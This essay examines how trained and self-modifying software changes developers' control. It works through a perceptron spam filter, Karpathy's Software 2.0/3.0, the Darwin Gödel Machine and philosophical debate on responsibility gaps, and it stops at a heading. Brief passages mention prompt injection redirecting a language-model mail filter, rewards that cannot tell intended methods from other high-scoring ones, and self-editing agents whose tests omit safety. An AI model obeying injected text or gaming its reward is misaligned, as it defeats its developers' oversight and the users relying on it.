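# The programmer as creator of self-developing software: what changes for control and accountability

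## What a developer decides when software is trained instead of written

In ordinary programming, a programmer writes instructions that a computer carries out one after another. To make a machine sort a list of names, the programmer writes the steps for sorting it, and if the list comes out wrong, one of the steps is wrong. In machine learning, the developer (the person or organisation that builds a system) chooses a measure of success, gathers examples or sets up an environment for trial and error, and runs a procedure that adjusts numbers inside the program until the measure improves. Those numbers determine what the program does, but nobody writes them, and in a large system nobody can explain their combined effect by reading them.

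Most spam filters, speech recognisers and driver-assistance systems are now trained rather than written, as are the language models behind chatbots. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 and 2008 that training turns the programmer from a coder into a mere creator of software that keeps developing by itself, and that people can no longer justly be held responsible for what some of these machines do. To judge that claim, we need to know what the developer still decides and what results from training without anyone deciding it.

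### A written rule

In explicit programming, a developer writes each instruction the computer follows. A mail filter written this way might consist of one line that flags a message as spam if it contains the word "free" and the sender is unknown. Anyone who can read that line can work out what the filter will do with any message.

In explicit programming, unlike in machine learning, every behaviour of the program comes from some line that a person wrote (or that a language model wrote for a person, as is now common), and someone can find that line, read it and change it. Developers can also foresee more of what explicit code will do, but not all of it, because real programs run to millions of lines and constantly surprise their programmers.

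### The same filter, trained

A trained system is software whose behaviour comes from an optimisation procedure that a developer runs on data or on trial and error. The trained version of the mail filter computes a score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Here x₁ is 1 if the message contains "free" and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 if the sender is unknown and 0 otherwise. The weights are w₁ and w₂, and b is added to every message's score. The filter flags a message if its score is above zero.

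The developer writes the formula but leaves all three numbers at zero, and a short procedure then adjusts them. It runs the filter on a message that somebody has already labeled as spam or legitimate. If the filter misses a piece of spam, the procedure adds the message's features to the weights and 1 to b. If the filter flags a legitimate message, the procedure subtracts the same amounts. If the filter is right, the numbers stay the same. Frank Rosenblatt devised this rule in the late 1950s, and in the machine his team built, electric motors turned the dials that held the weights.

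Message A contains "free", comes from an unknown sender, and is spam. Its score is 0, so the filter misses it, and the correction sets the weights to (1, 1) and b to 1. Message B comes from an unknown sender, doesn't contain "free", and is legitimate. It scores 2, so the filter wrongly flags it, and the correction changes the weights to (1, 0) and b to 0. The filter now classifies both messages correctly.

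Then message C arrives from a sender the recipient knows, and it contains the word "free". It scores 1, so the filter flags it. Nobody decided this, since the developer wrote no line about known senders and no example resembled C. The order of the examples also affected the result. If C had come second instead of B, the weights would have been (0, 1) with b = 0, and B would have been the legitimate message flagged as spam instead of C.

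The developer can train on C as legitimate. That correction sets the weights to (0, 0) and b to −1, so every message scores −1 and the filter flags nothing, which means it no longer flags A. Training on A, B and C repeatedly does eventually work, after twelve corrections. The entries below show the two weights and then b.

| Pass | After A (spam) | After B (legitimate) | After C (legitimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
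| 1 | (1, 1), 1 | (1, 0), 0 | (0, 0), −1 |
| 2 | (1, 1), 0 | (1, 0), −1 | no change |
| 3 | (2, 1), 0 | (2, 0), −1 | (1, 0), −2 |
| 4 | (2, 1), −1 | no change | (1, 1), −2 |
| 5 | (2, 2), −1 | (2, 1), −2 | no change |
| 6 | no change | no change | no change |

The final weights are (2, 1) with b = −2. A scores 1, B scores −1, and C scores exactly 0, the highest score that still gets through. A message with neither feature scores −2 and also gets through, though no example covered it. The trained filter now agrees with the written rule above on all four possible messages.

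The written and trained filters respond differently to corrections. Suppose the developer had started with a cruder rule, "flag anything that contains 'free'", which is equivalent to the weights (1, 0) with b = 0. After a complaint about C, the developer adds "and the sender is unknown". C now gets through and A stays flagged, as anyone can confirm by reading the rule. From the same starting point, the trained filter needed ten more corrections and missed A in each of the next four passes. This happened because the messages share the numbers being adjusted. A and C both depend on w₁, A and B both depend on w₂, and every message depends on b, so the training procedure cannot adjust the score of one message without affecting others. Modern training is much smoother because it takes smaller steps and averages over many examples, but those examples still share the same numbers.

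The choice of formula in the example is also a decision, though it is easy to overlook. Suppose the right rule were "flag a message that has exactly one of the two features". That would require w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, but also b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0. Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0, which contradicts the last condition. No amount of data would produce this rule, because the developer excluded it by choosing the formula, quite possibly without noticing.

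### Where the developer's work goes

In the 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, Andrej Karpathy, then head of artificial intelligence at the carmaker Tesla, named this change. He called the code that people write Software 1.0 and the weights of a neural network Software 2.0. A neural network is roughly the spam filter's formula repeated and stacked in layers, and a typical one at that time had millions of weights. Karpathy pictures all possible programs as a space, in which a programmer who writes each line picks out one point. A developer who trains a network instead states a goal and writes a skeleton (the network's architecture) that marks off a region of the space. A computer then searches that region for a program that meets the goal.

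On this account, the dataset and the architecture are the real source code, and training compiles them into a working program. So some people on a team edit and grow the datasets, while a smaller number maintain the training code and the tools around it. When the network fails on a rare case, the team adds labelled examples of that case and trains again, as the developer of the spam filter did with C.

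Karpathy also writes that "No human is involved in writing this code". This is true of the weights, but people still made decisions that shaped the filter. Somebody chose the goal, somebody chose the skeleton, and somebody labelled message C legitimate. If that last person had chosen the other label, the filter would have come out differently, and nobody reviewing the training code would have noticed anything wrong. Training spreads the remaining decisions over more people, some of whom would not think of themselves as programmers.

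A pass through a typical network takes the same number of arithmetic operations and the same amount of memory every time, so the developer can rule out endless loops and memory leaks, which is hard to do in a large hand-written program. (For a language model, this holds only for each fragment of text it produces, and the number of fragments varies.) But the developer gives up knowing how the network reached its answer. Karpathy expected that people in many fields would have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't. He also warned that networks can fail silently, for instance by taking on biases from datasets too large for anyone to inspect.

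In a June 2025 talk, *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy recalled that Tesla's driver-assistance system began as a large body of hand-written C++ with some neural networks for recognising images. As the networks grew, the engineers moved more functions into them, such as combining images from several cameras over time, and deleted the C++ that had performed those functions.

### Several objectives in a row

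The objective is the measure of success that training pushes a system to improve. The spam filter's objective is to agree with the labels. Developers train a language model on several objectives in sequence and choose each one. *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) describes the recipe that the laboratories had settled on by the start of that year. The first stage, pretraining, adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next fragment of text across a vast collection of writing. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are good answers for the model to imitate.

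The later stages use reinforcement learning, in which the developer supplies no model answers. The system tries something, a number called the reward comes back, and the procedure makes well-rewarded actions more likely. In symbols, the procedure adjusts the weights θ to raise

J(θ) = E[R(s, a)]

that is, the average reward R for taking action a in situation s. The reward may come from people's judgements of the model's answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or, in the stage that Karpathy reports as the main addition of 2025, from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code works.

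Training with a reward leaves more to the procedure than training with labelled examples does, because a reward only grades what the system tried, without specifying the correct answer as a message's label does or how to score well. Karpathy observes that models trained on checkable problems learned to break them into intermediate calculations, although the reward concerned only the outcome. That surprise was welcome, but an unwelcome one could arise in the same way, since the reward formula does not distinguish the methods the developer intended from others that score equally well.

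### Programs in English

In the 2025 talk, Karpathy added a third kind of software, which he calls Software 3.0. A large language model follows instructions in ordinary language, so the instruction, or prompt, works as a program. His example is deciding whether a text is favourable or hostile. A developer can write Python code for this, train a network on labelled texts, or ask a language model in English with a few examples. The mail filter would become a sentence such as "Flag unsolicited advertising, but let through anything from a clinic or a school."

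As in explicit programming, the developer again has a text to read and edit, but its words act only through the model's weights. Another company has often trained those weights, and the same sentence may work differently on a different model. Karpathy lists some of the resulting problems. Models of that period could solve hard problems and then state that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They also did not firmly separate the developer's instructions from the text they were processing, so a hostile text could redirect them, an attack called prompt injection. This is a particular problem for a mail filter, because the spammer writes part of the input in the same language the developer used for the rule.

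When the task is programming itself, Karpathy describes a division of labour in which the model generates code and a person verifies it. The model may produce a thousand-line change at once, but he still has to make sure that it introduces no bugs or security holes, so he prefers small steps. In Cursor, a code editor built around language models, a programmer can accept short completions, ask for a change to one passage or file, or let the model work across the whole project. Karpathy calls this range of options an autonomy slider, and the programmer decides where to set it.

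### Software that changes after release

For Matthias's claim, self-developing software includes every system whose behaviour comes from training, from learning in use, or from changes it makes to its own code. Most of it today belongs to the first group, and its weights stop changing at release. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this the train-then-fix approach and give the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with fixed weights. Language models mostly follow the same pattern. According to *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), a deployed model is given an enormous variety of tasks "yet gains nothing from these interactions".

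There are large exceptions. Cursor Tab, the part of Cursor that predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. Behdin and colleagues report that its developers collect users' reactions, retrain, and release new weights every one and a half to two hours. The method more or less requires this pace, because it needs data from the current version, and each update makes the earlier data stale. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. At this pace, someone who spent a working day examining one version would finish after four or five newer ones had gone out.

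Since 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft has matched drivers to passengers with software that keeps learning while in use. Each assignment moves a driver to another part of town, so the system changes the situation it learns from. Lyft's team admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult" and ran extensive experiments before releasing it globally. The release added more than $30 million a year in revenue. Behdin and colleagues argue for continual learning and chose successful cases, so we can't tell from these two cases how often it goes wrong.

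The main drawback of changing a model's weights after release may well be weaker oversight. *Position* treats the frozen system as a missed opportunity, but *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points to the benefits of freezing. Between release and retirement, a model accumulates test results, reviews by people who have tried to break it, and sometimes an outside body's approval, all of which refer to one particular set of weights. Once the operator changes the weights, those records describe a system that is no longer running. One way around the problem is to leave the weights alone and let the system keep notes, which people could at least read. *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) reproduces one such proposal by Karpathy, in which a model would write down general lessons from its work and consult them the next time.

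Programmers have long written code that alters its own instructions while it runs, as an alternative to ordinary branching (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). A language model can now propose the alterations. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a single coding agent. An agent is a system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little supervision of each step. In each round, an agent from an archive of saved versions studied the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature for itself, and wrote it into its own code. The experimenters' program then tested the new version and added it to the archive if it ran and could still edit code. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The improvements included a tool for finer file edits and making several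 attempts at a task.

The underlying model's weights and the procedure for choosing which agents to develop further stayed fixed. People also chose the tests, ran everything in an isolated environment with time limits, and kept a full record of the changes so that they could trace any version back to its ancestors and return to an earlier one. Instead of deciding what the code should be, the developer now decided the conditions for keeping it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if the tests leave out something that matters, such as safety, the loop may make that omission worse with each generation.

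*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the self-improvement procedure editable too, so the software could change how it produces changes. The language model and the tests stayed fixed, and in the main experiments so did the method for choosing which versions to build on. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another system, Live-SWE-Agent, that revises its own tools in the middle of a task. Unless its developer builds in a pause, no one can review a change before the system uses it.

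### Predicting, steering and correcting

Developers' control over self-developing software can usefully be divided into three abilities: predicting what a system will do, steering it, and correcting it. Discussions of such software often treat control as one thing that developers either have or have lost.

Prediction is complete in the spam example because only four kinds of message exist and anyone can check them all. With 300 yes-or-no features there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ kinds. A developer could still learn something from reading the weights, which is hardly possible in a deep network, but could test only a tiny fraction of the cases. The developer could still steer this larger filter fairly well, adding legitimate messages to the data and expecting fewer wrongful flags overall, without being able to name the messages whose verdicts will change. Correction needs someone to notice the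 fault, a way to change the behaviour, and some assurance that the change has not broken anything else. That assurance was missing in the spam example, where the repair for C let A through.

A developer can gain one of these three abilities while losing another. A frozen model is easier to predict because testers have a fixed object to study, but its faults remain until the next round of training. Cursor Tab's developers can correct a fault within hours, but they have less time to learn how any one version behaves. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers could not foresee which features would appear, but the changes were in readable code and they could undo every one. Any claim that developers have lost control should therefore specify which ability they have lost.

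The deployer, the person or organisation that puts a system to use, also has some control over it, though they often bought it from somebody else. A mail provider that buys a spam filter may not be able to retrain it, but it decides whether flagged messages go to a folder the user can check or are permanently deleted.

### Responsible, accountable, liable

Suppose message C was from a clinic offering a patient a free appointment the next morning, and the mail provider deleted it. People who ask who is responsible may mean any of several things.

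A person is morally responsible for an outcome when it is fitting to blame or praise them for it. This depends on factors such as what they knew, what they could have found out, and what they could have done instead. The developer never chose to block the clinic, but releasing a filter trained on only two messages would still be careless. The developer could be blamed for that carelessness, even if not for blocking the clinic.

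Accountability is an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. A person can be accountable without having done anything wrong. For example, the provider's head of engineering may have to account for the deletion to a regulator, and may do so successfully by showing that the tests were thorough and the failure was highly unusual.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and the law can impose it with or without fault. A court might order the provider to pay the patient even if every engineer acted properly, or order no payment even if one of them behaved badly.

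Practitioners tend to treat accountability, blame and liability as the same thing. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes Karpathy on professionals who direct coding agents: "You're still responsible for your software just as before". As a standard of professional conduct, this is a sensible demand for accountability. It is a separate question whether it would be fair to blame the programmer for a fault that no reasonable check could have caught, and another whether the programmer, the employer or the company that trained the model would have to pay for it.

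## Philosophical arguments on whether anyone is responsible for learned behaviour

Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame a programmer for a fault that no reasonable check could have caught. He also thinks that for a growing class of machines it would be just as unjust to blame anyone else. He called this a responsibility gap, where it seems that someone should be blamed for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for blame. Most of his critics accept that developers cannot predict everything a trained system will do, but they disagree with him about what follows from that.

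### From coder to creator

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. The maker passes control to the operator by describing in a manual how the machine behaves. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are at fault, but the maker is at fault if the candle explodes, because nobody expects a candle to do that. In both cases, responsibility lies with whoever had control. Matthias uses a fairly strict definition of control, taken from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person must know the particular facts surrounding an action and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives based on those facts.

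He then describes how programmers gave up this control, one technique at a time. He begins with an idealised programmer who can find and replace any faulty statement, so every error is the programmer's own.

In logic programming, the programmer states facts and rules and leaves the computer to search for conclusions, so the programmer no longer knows in what order the computer will carry out the steps. Matthias doesn't think this matters much, since anyone can still read the facts and rules and correct them.

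A neural network contains no list of its knowledge, so nobody can look up what it has learned or, more importantly in Matthias's view, what it has failed to learn.

The kind of reinforcement learning he has in mind continues after release, so earlier tests go out of date. Some of what the system tries will also fail, and its creator has to permit errors that a coder would remove.

In genetic programming, a computer generates a population of programs, discards those that do badly and recombines the rest. The designer of a neural network still chooses its architecture, inputs and outputs. The designer of a simpler genetic algorithm at least chooses the symbols in which it expresses solutions, such as "left" and "right" for getting through a maze. Matthias thinks genetic programming removes even this choice. He overstates the loss, since somebody still has to decide what counts as doing badly,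 just as experimenters chose the tests that new versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine had to pass.

Finally, autonomous agents act where their creator cannot see them, such as on another computer or another planet, and the creator may learn of a fault long after it happened.

Matthias writes that as the creator's influence shrinks, the influence of the operating environment grows, and the programmer in effect transfers part of the control to that environment. But the environment does not receive control in Matthias's own strict sense, because the people who use a learning machine influence it without knowing how, and none of them can choose what it will do next. Nobody gains the control that the programmer gives up, which is why Matthias finds a responsibility gap rather than a new person to blame.

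### The learning elevator

His best-known example is a bank of elevators in an office tower. The software keeps adjusting to the traffic: if there is a conference on the 34th floor for a week, it learns to leave idle cars waiting there, and afterwards it has to change again. One day it keeps an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, and the delay costs a lot of money. The manufacturer replies that the elevator had altered its own parameters since delivery, so that nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented this particular wait. Set out as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

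1. A person is justly responsible for a harm only if they had control over it, meaning knowledge of the relevant facts and a choice among alternatives.
2. The maker of a machine that learns in use can neither predict nor avert its particular harmful acts.
3. The operator can't do so either, because no manual describes what the machine will do and nobody can supervise it closely enough.
4. Nobody else had control over those acts.
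5. So nobody is justly responsible for them.

Matthias supports the claim about operators with two examples. Sixteen elevators serving ninety floors involve too many variables for a person to follow in real time. A program that looks for lung cancer in tissue samples may be used in a rural area that has no pathologist, and if a pathologist were available to check each diagnosis, nobody would need the program.

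This conclusion is a problem, he argues, because we still feel that justice requires holding somebody responsible, and because we cannot do without such machines. The claim that we need them is plausible for the cancer program but much less so for the elevators, since people worked in tall buildings long before elevators could learn. Even when a society does need a technology, the company that sells it could usually have chosen not to.

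Matthias makes two concessions in footnotes, and much of the case against him depends on giving them more weight than he did. The first is that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling elevators of this type if the manual failed to warn buyers properly. He calls this a different point, and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. The second is that makers can know statistics, for instance that 97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance. He says that a statistic is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help to settle who is responsible.

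In 2008 Matthias proposed solving the problem with five criteria under which the law could treat a machine itself as responsible, without first settling whether it has a mind. He thought "quasi-responsibility", an idea of the information ethicist Bernd Stahl, might also work. It would let people ascribe responsibility to a computer for social purposes without claiming that the computer is a moral agent. Under either proposal, the machine held responsible owns nothing and can't mind being blamed, so some person or company would probably have to answer for what it does.

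### Averting what nobody predicted

Matthias conflates predicting a harm with preventing it. The elevator's manufacturer cannot predict which passenger will be left waiting too long, but it can write a line of ordinary code that sends the nearest free car to anyone who has waited five minutes. The learning part of the software then works within that limit, whatever patterns it learns from the traffic. If the manufacturer left the line out, it had enough control to prevent the harm and didn't use it.

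This reply does not work in every case. A programmer cannot write a rule that prevents the cancer program from raising false alarms, because anyone who could write that rule would not need the program. Developers mostly train systems for tasks whose right answers they cannot specify, and Matthias's premise is much harder to dismiss for those tasks.

Statistics are also more useful than Matthias allows. If tests find a half-hour wait in one elevator call out of 100,000, and a building has 5,000 calls a day, the maker should expect such a wait about once every twenty days. The maker then knows about a harm, though not who will wait or when, and a customer could reasonably ask why the company thought that rate acceptable. But the estimate depends on the elevator behaving as it did in the tests, so Matthias's argument is stronger for software that keeps learning in use, like Lyft's matching of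 drivers and passengers, than for the many systems whose weights stop changing at release.

### Tracing the harm to an earlier decision

People are often held responsible for things they could not control at the time. A drunk driver may be unable to brake soon enough, but he could have chosen not to drive. Philosophers call this tracing, because they trace responsibility for the crash back to when the driver still had control.

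Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, apply the idea to machines. They distinguish operators, who contribute directly to what a system does, from enablers such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. Blame can be traced from one person to another. If somebody sabotages a car, the saboteur is to blame for the crash although someone else was driving. In one of their examples, the safety officers and managers of an industrial plant fail to put crucial safety measures in place, a machine breaks down, and a worker is injured. The people running the machine have an excuse, but the managers don't. A self-driving car has no operator, and if its engineers were negligent, blame for the accident traces back to them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks don't think a company can escape blame by giving a job to a machine for that purpose, because the company is to blame for doing so.

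However, tracing requires an earlier fault by the manufacturer, such as leaving out the five-minute limit or hiding the risk from buyers. If the manufacturer tested the elevators thoroughly, limited them sensibly and warned everyone, then selling them was nothing like driving drunk. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept this and would call the long wait an accident for which no one is to blame.

Vincenzo Calderonio, a researcher in legal informatics, instead looks for the person who started the machine. In *The Start Button Problem* (2025), he imagines a car factory that runs without people, except that somebody must press a button to start each production cycle. In the first scenario, everything goes to plan, and he holds the person who pressed the button responsible for the finished car, because it would not exist without them. In the second, a part is missing, so the robots make a substitute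 from other parts, and the finished car differs from its design. Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything, because they only carried out a program that already allowed for adaptation. But he admits that holding the button-presser fully responsible for a harmful result "may be too much", because that person could neither foresee nor control it.

His admission is hard to avoid, because being necessary for an outcome is not enough to make someone responsible for it. The factory could not have run without its electricity supplier either, and nobody blames the supplier for the car. The argument may well show that the robots are not to blame, but that rules out only one candidate and does not fill the responsibility gap.

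### Human choices at five layers

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, finds human choices at five layers across a system's life. Investors and developers choose the objective. Developers choose the data, the architecture and the feedback that shapes the system's behaviour. Deployers choose the audience, the standing instructions and the safeguards. Users decide what to ask for. Those who keep the system in use have a continuing duty to watch it and step in when it fails. Hilbert is a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, and declares that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI.

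Hilbert is right that every form of machine learning has the first layer, a human choice of the measure that training improves. This is true even of "unsupervised" learning, where nobody labels the data. Bad outcomes often result from that choice. Hilbert cites a program of the kind that American health systems use to select patients for extra care. It favoured white patients over sicker Black patients because its designers had made it predict the cost of care instead of medical need.

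Matthias's elevator might have the same sort of flaw. His software minimises overall waiting time. Suppose one schedule makes each of 100 passengers wait 40 seconds, and another makes 99 of them wait 20 seconds and the last one half an hour. The averages are 40 seconds and 37.8 seconds, so the software should choose the second schedule. In that case, the executive lost the morning because the developer chose an objective that favours such a schedule, not because of an accident of learning.

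Still, Matthias could accept all five layers. He never denied that creators make choices, and an intention about average waits doesn't extend to this executive. Hilbert deals with the difference by grading responsibility according to how specific the intention was, on the legal scale from purpose through knowledge and recklessness to negligence. The maker of a die with the same number on every face knows what will come up, whereas the maker of a fair die chooses only the probabilities. Suppose that rolling the same number five times in a row would cause damage. Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01%, which is right for a number named in advance (1 in 7,776), but for any number it is 1 in 1,296, or about 0.08%. If a million people each roll five times, the maker can expect around 770 damaging streaks but can't name any of the people who will roll them. In Hilbert's view, a clear warning could then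 shift responsibility to whoever rolls the die. He regards a language model as a die with an astronomical number of sides, whose weighting the developer has shaped.

He also appeals to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense to deny intending the means one takes to a chosen end. Her argument supports him less than he thinks, because she was writing about means that a person takes. When a training procedure produces a method of getting a high score, the developer may not know what that method is, let alone have chosen it.

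According to Hilbert, the chain from human intention to output would break only if software replaced its own objective with goals that did not derive from any earlier human choice. He says no such software exists.

### Harms of a kind that nobody foresaw

Hilbert's argument relies more on foreseeability than on intention. He requires that people's decisions made a category of output a foreseeable risk of what they were doing, even if no one foresaw the particular output. He also asks whether a reasonable alternative design could have reduced that risk.

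Ordinary moral judgement supports him. Someone who throws roof tiles into a busy street without looking cannot foresee whom the tiles will hit, and nobody accepts this as an excuse. The test also counts against Matthias's own examples. Besides the elevator and the cancer program, he describes a Mars vehicle that learns from experience which terrain is easy to cross and then falls into a hole, and a robot pet that learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child. Although nobody foresaw the galloping, anyone can foresee that a machine moving around a family's home may run into a child, that a vehicle may fall into a hole, and that an elevator may keep someone waiting.

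Foresight alone does not make a person blameworthy, because blame also requires that the person should have acted differently. The programmer of the cancer system foresaw false alarms and deliberately accepted more of them in order to miss fewer cancers. If that was the right choice, the programmer is not to blame when a false alarm frightens a healthy patient, even though the programmer expected such harm.

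The harder problem is how broadly to describe the harm. A plaintiff can always make it foreseeable by calling it "harm to a passenger", and a manufacturer can always make it unforeseeable by calling it "a half-hour wait on the 34th floor after a conference". Hilbert's question about alternative designs helps somewhat. An engineer can act on "long waits for a few passengers" but not on "something bad", and it seems fair to judge people by the most specific description they could have acted on.

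Some harms will be of a kind that nobody foresaw or could reasonably have foreseen, and under Hilbert's test no one is responsible for these at the time of release. His fifth layer starts to matter once cases come to light. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which Hilbert calculates as 630,000 of 900 million people. The figure doesn't show that the chatbot caused their condition, but since publishing it the company can hardly call such harm unforeseeable. Whether its developers could have foreseen it before the first reports is open to dispute. If they couldn't, people harmed before then have no one to hold responsible under the test. Public funds or insurance, which Hilbert discusses, might compensate them, but without assigning blame to anyone.

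A critic of Matthias might answer that a company can foresee that a powerful and poorly understood system will cause some kind of harm that nobody has thought of. This argument is strong when the stakes are high and the company has reason to suspect trouble, because it then risks other people's safety by releasing the system. As a general rule, the argument is too broad, because it would also condemn the inventors of almost every new medicine and machine.

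### Too many people to hold responsible

Maximilian Kiener, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues in his 2024 article *AI and Responsibility* that a person can be "strictly" answerable for a harm, meaning answerable without fault. He starts with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be appalling if he told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that the driver is strictly answerable. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. The parents may then demand that the driver acknowledge his part, explain what he did and assure them that he took care.

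To support this, Kiener borrows an argument from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you promised to take your children to the beach and couldn't, your original reason for taking them still gives you a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. Similarly, the driver had reason to avoid hitting anyone, and since he failed, the next best thing includes answering to the family. Kiener calls this an inference to the best explanation and does not claim that it is conclusive proof.

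He then replaces the driver with a self-driving vehicle, built by an engineer called Carol and owned by Dan. Carol's software speeds up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes treats a brief gap in the fog as a clear road. Dan has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly on wet surfaces. Neither choice alone would have caused a crash, but together they do. Because Carol and Dan both contributed to the crash and were both obliged to guard against it, each must answer for the whole accident. Adding testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants does not dilute anyone's answerability, though it may affect how strongly each is obliged to answer. Only people whose work played no part in the crash are exempt, as Carol would be if she had merely built a faulty backup system that never came into operation.

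Kiener finds an abundance of responsible people, which creates a practical dilemma. Nobody has the means to demand answers from all of them, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

Matthias describes two forms of responsibility, being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs and being a fitting target of resentment or praise, and he makes control a condition of both. Kiener gives good reasons for thinking that a person can owe an explanation without having had control. This doesn't settle whether blame also requires control, but Kiener replies that it is unclear why anyone would still need blame once a fair practice of answering is in place, except where the answers reveal a fault.

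Not everyone will find that enough. In *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, Michael Da Silva (2024) points out that an explanation may not fill the gap when redress seems to be missing. He reports that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps. In a culpability gap, nobody is to blame. In a moral accountability gap, people become less able to reflect on their own conduct and to explain that of others. In a public accountability gap, people can't get reasons for what was done. In an active responsibility gap, people don't properly understand how their own actions relate to those of the technology. Engineers who could explain the elevator's schedule to the stranded executive would help with the two accountability gaps, and better training for the building's managers might help with the active responsibility gap. Even then, the executive could still find nobody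 at fault, which is why Da Silva thinks that only the culpability gap is the problem Matthias and his successors were discussing.

Kiener's account has the same limit as Hilbert's. The obligations he describes concern types of harm, so they cover the crash in the fog. But if no one could have known that a type of harm was possible, it is hard to see who was obliged to guard against it.

### Many hands

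The responsibility gap may not be a new problem. Political theorists have long discussed the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is difficult to say who is responsible for it. In *Uncovering the Gap*, the philosopher Joan Llorca Albareda (2024) argues that the gap reduces to older problems like this one. On this view, if an AI system is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, we should think of it as we think of responsible collectives such as companies. If it can't bear responsibility, even if it is a moral agent in some thinner sense, only the people around it can be responsible, and the problem is again one of many hands. Llorca Albareda accepts that AI adds new objects of responsibility, namely large and complex databases and the criteria used in training, and that AI systems are very numerous and widespread.

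There is certainly a resemblance. Da Silva describes a three-member committee at a firm owned by its employees, which will cut pay to finance safety measures only if a majority says yes on each of three separate issues. The members might vote like this:

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Supports the cut overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | yes | yes | no | no |
| Second member | yes | no | yes | no |
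| Third member | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | |

The pay cut passes even though every member opposed it. A fixed procedure has turned reasonable contributions into a result nobody chose, without any machine learning. A training procedure can do the same with the work of labellers, engineers and users.

But three people are hardly many, and a responsibility gap seems possible with even fewer. If one person designed, trained, sold and maintained a learning elevator alone, the number of people involved could not obscure who was responsible, yet that person still couldn't predict whom the elevator would keep waiting. Counting the passengers as contributors, since their journeys shape what the software learns, would not add anyone to blame, because they had no idea they were teaching it. Matthias worries that there may be no one at fault, whereas the problem of many hands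 is that the people at fault are harder to find.

### From a responsibility gap to a control gap

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define it as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that there can only be a reason to do what is possible. So if blame is fitting, someone can be blamed, and the definition contradicts itself.

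The argument is valid, but a defender can avoid its conclusion in two ways. The defender can deny that having a reason to do something requires being able to do it, since a man who has gone bankrupt still seems to have a reason to repay his friend. Or the defender can change the definition, which I think most would prefer.

Da Silva defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories allow us to assign and how much strong intuitions suggest somebody should bear. On that definition, a gap can exist where blame seems fitting but is not.

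Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the intuition is unreliable. In what they call the anthropomorphic mistake, people imagine a human doing what the machine did, notice that they would blame the human, and conclude that somebody must be to blame for the machine. A machine without moral understanding is more like a young child, whom nobody blames. The comparison is a good one, but when a child does damage, people look to the parents. Hilbert uses the same analogy to argue that parents, and by extension developers, must answer for how they brought the child up and what they let it do.

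Veluwenkamp and Hindriks want to replace the concept of a responsibility gap with that of a control gap, which exists when the control an agent actually has falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. They measure the shortfall by risk. A drunk driver exposes others to more risk than is morally acceptable, even if he gets home safely, whereas a sober and careful driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes does not. So a control gap can exist before any accident, and enablers have a duty to close it even if no one has been harmed.

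They describe four ways to do so. Enablers can make the artificial agent a genuine moral agent, which is not yet an option for elevators. They can give operators meaningful control, for instance by making sure a building manager can see the waiting times and knows how to redirect a car. They can add safety barriers, such as the five-minute limit. Finally, they can restrict where the machine runs, perhaps by keeping learning elevators out of hospitals.

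As advice to developers, this is more useful than anything in the debate about blame, because it tells them what to do before harm occurs. It doesn't settle who is to blame afterwards as neatly as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest. They write that if an artificial agent has a control gap, its enablers must have failed in their duty. But enablers might do everything anyone could reasonably ask and still leave a risk nobody knows about. They would then have an excuse, even though the system was more dangerous than it should be.

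### The best case for the gap

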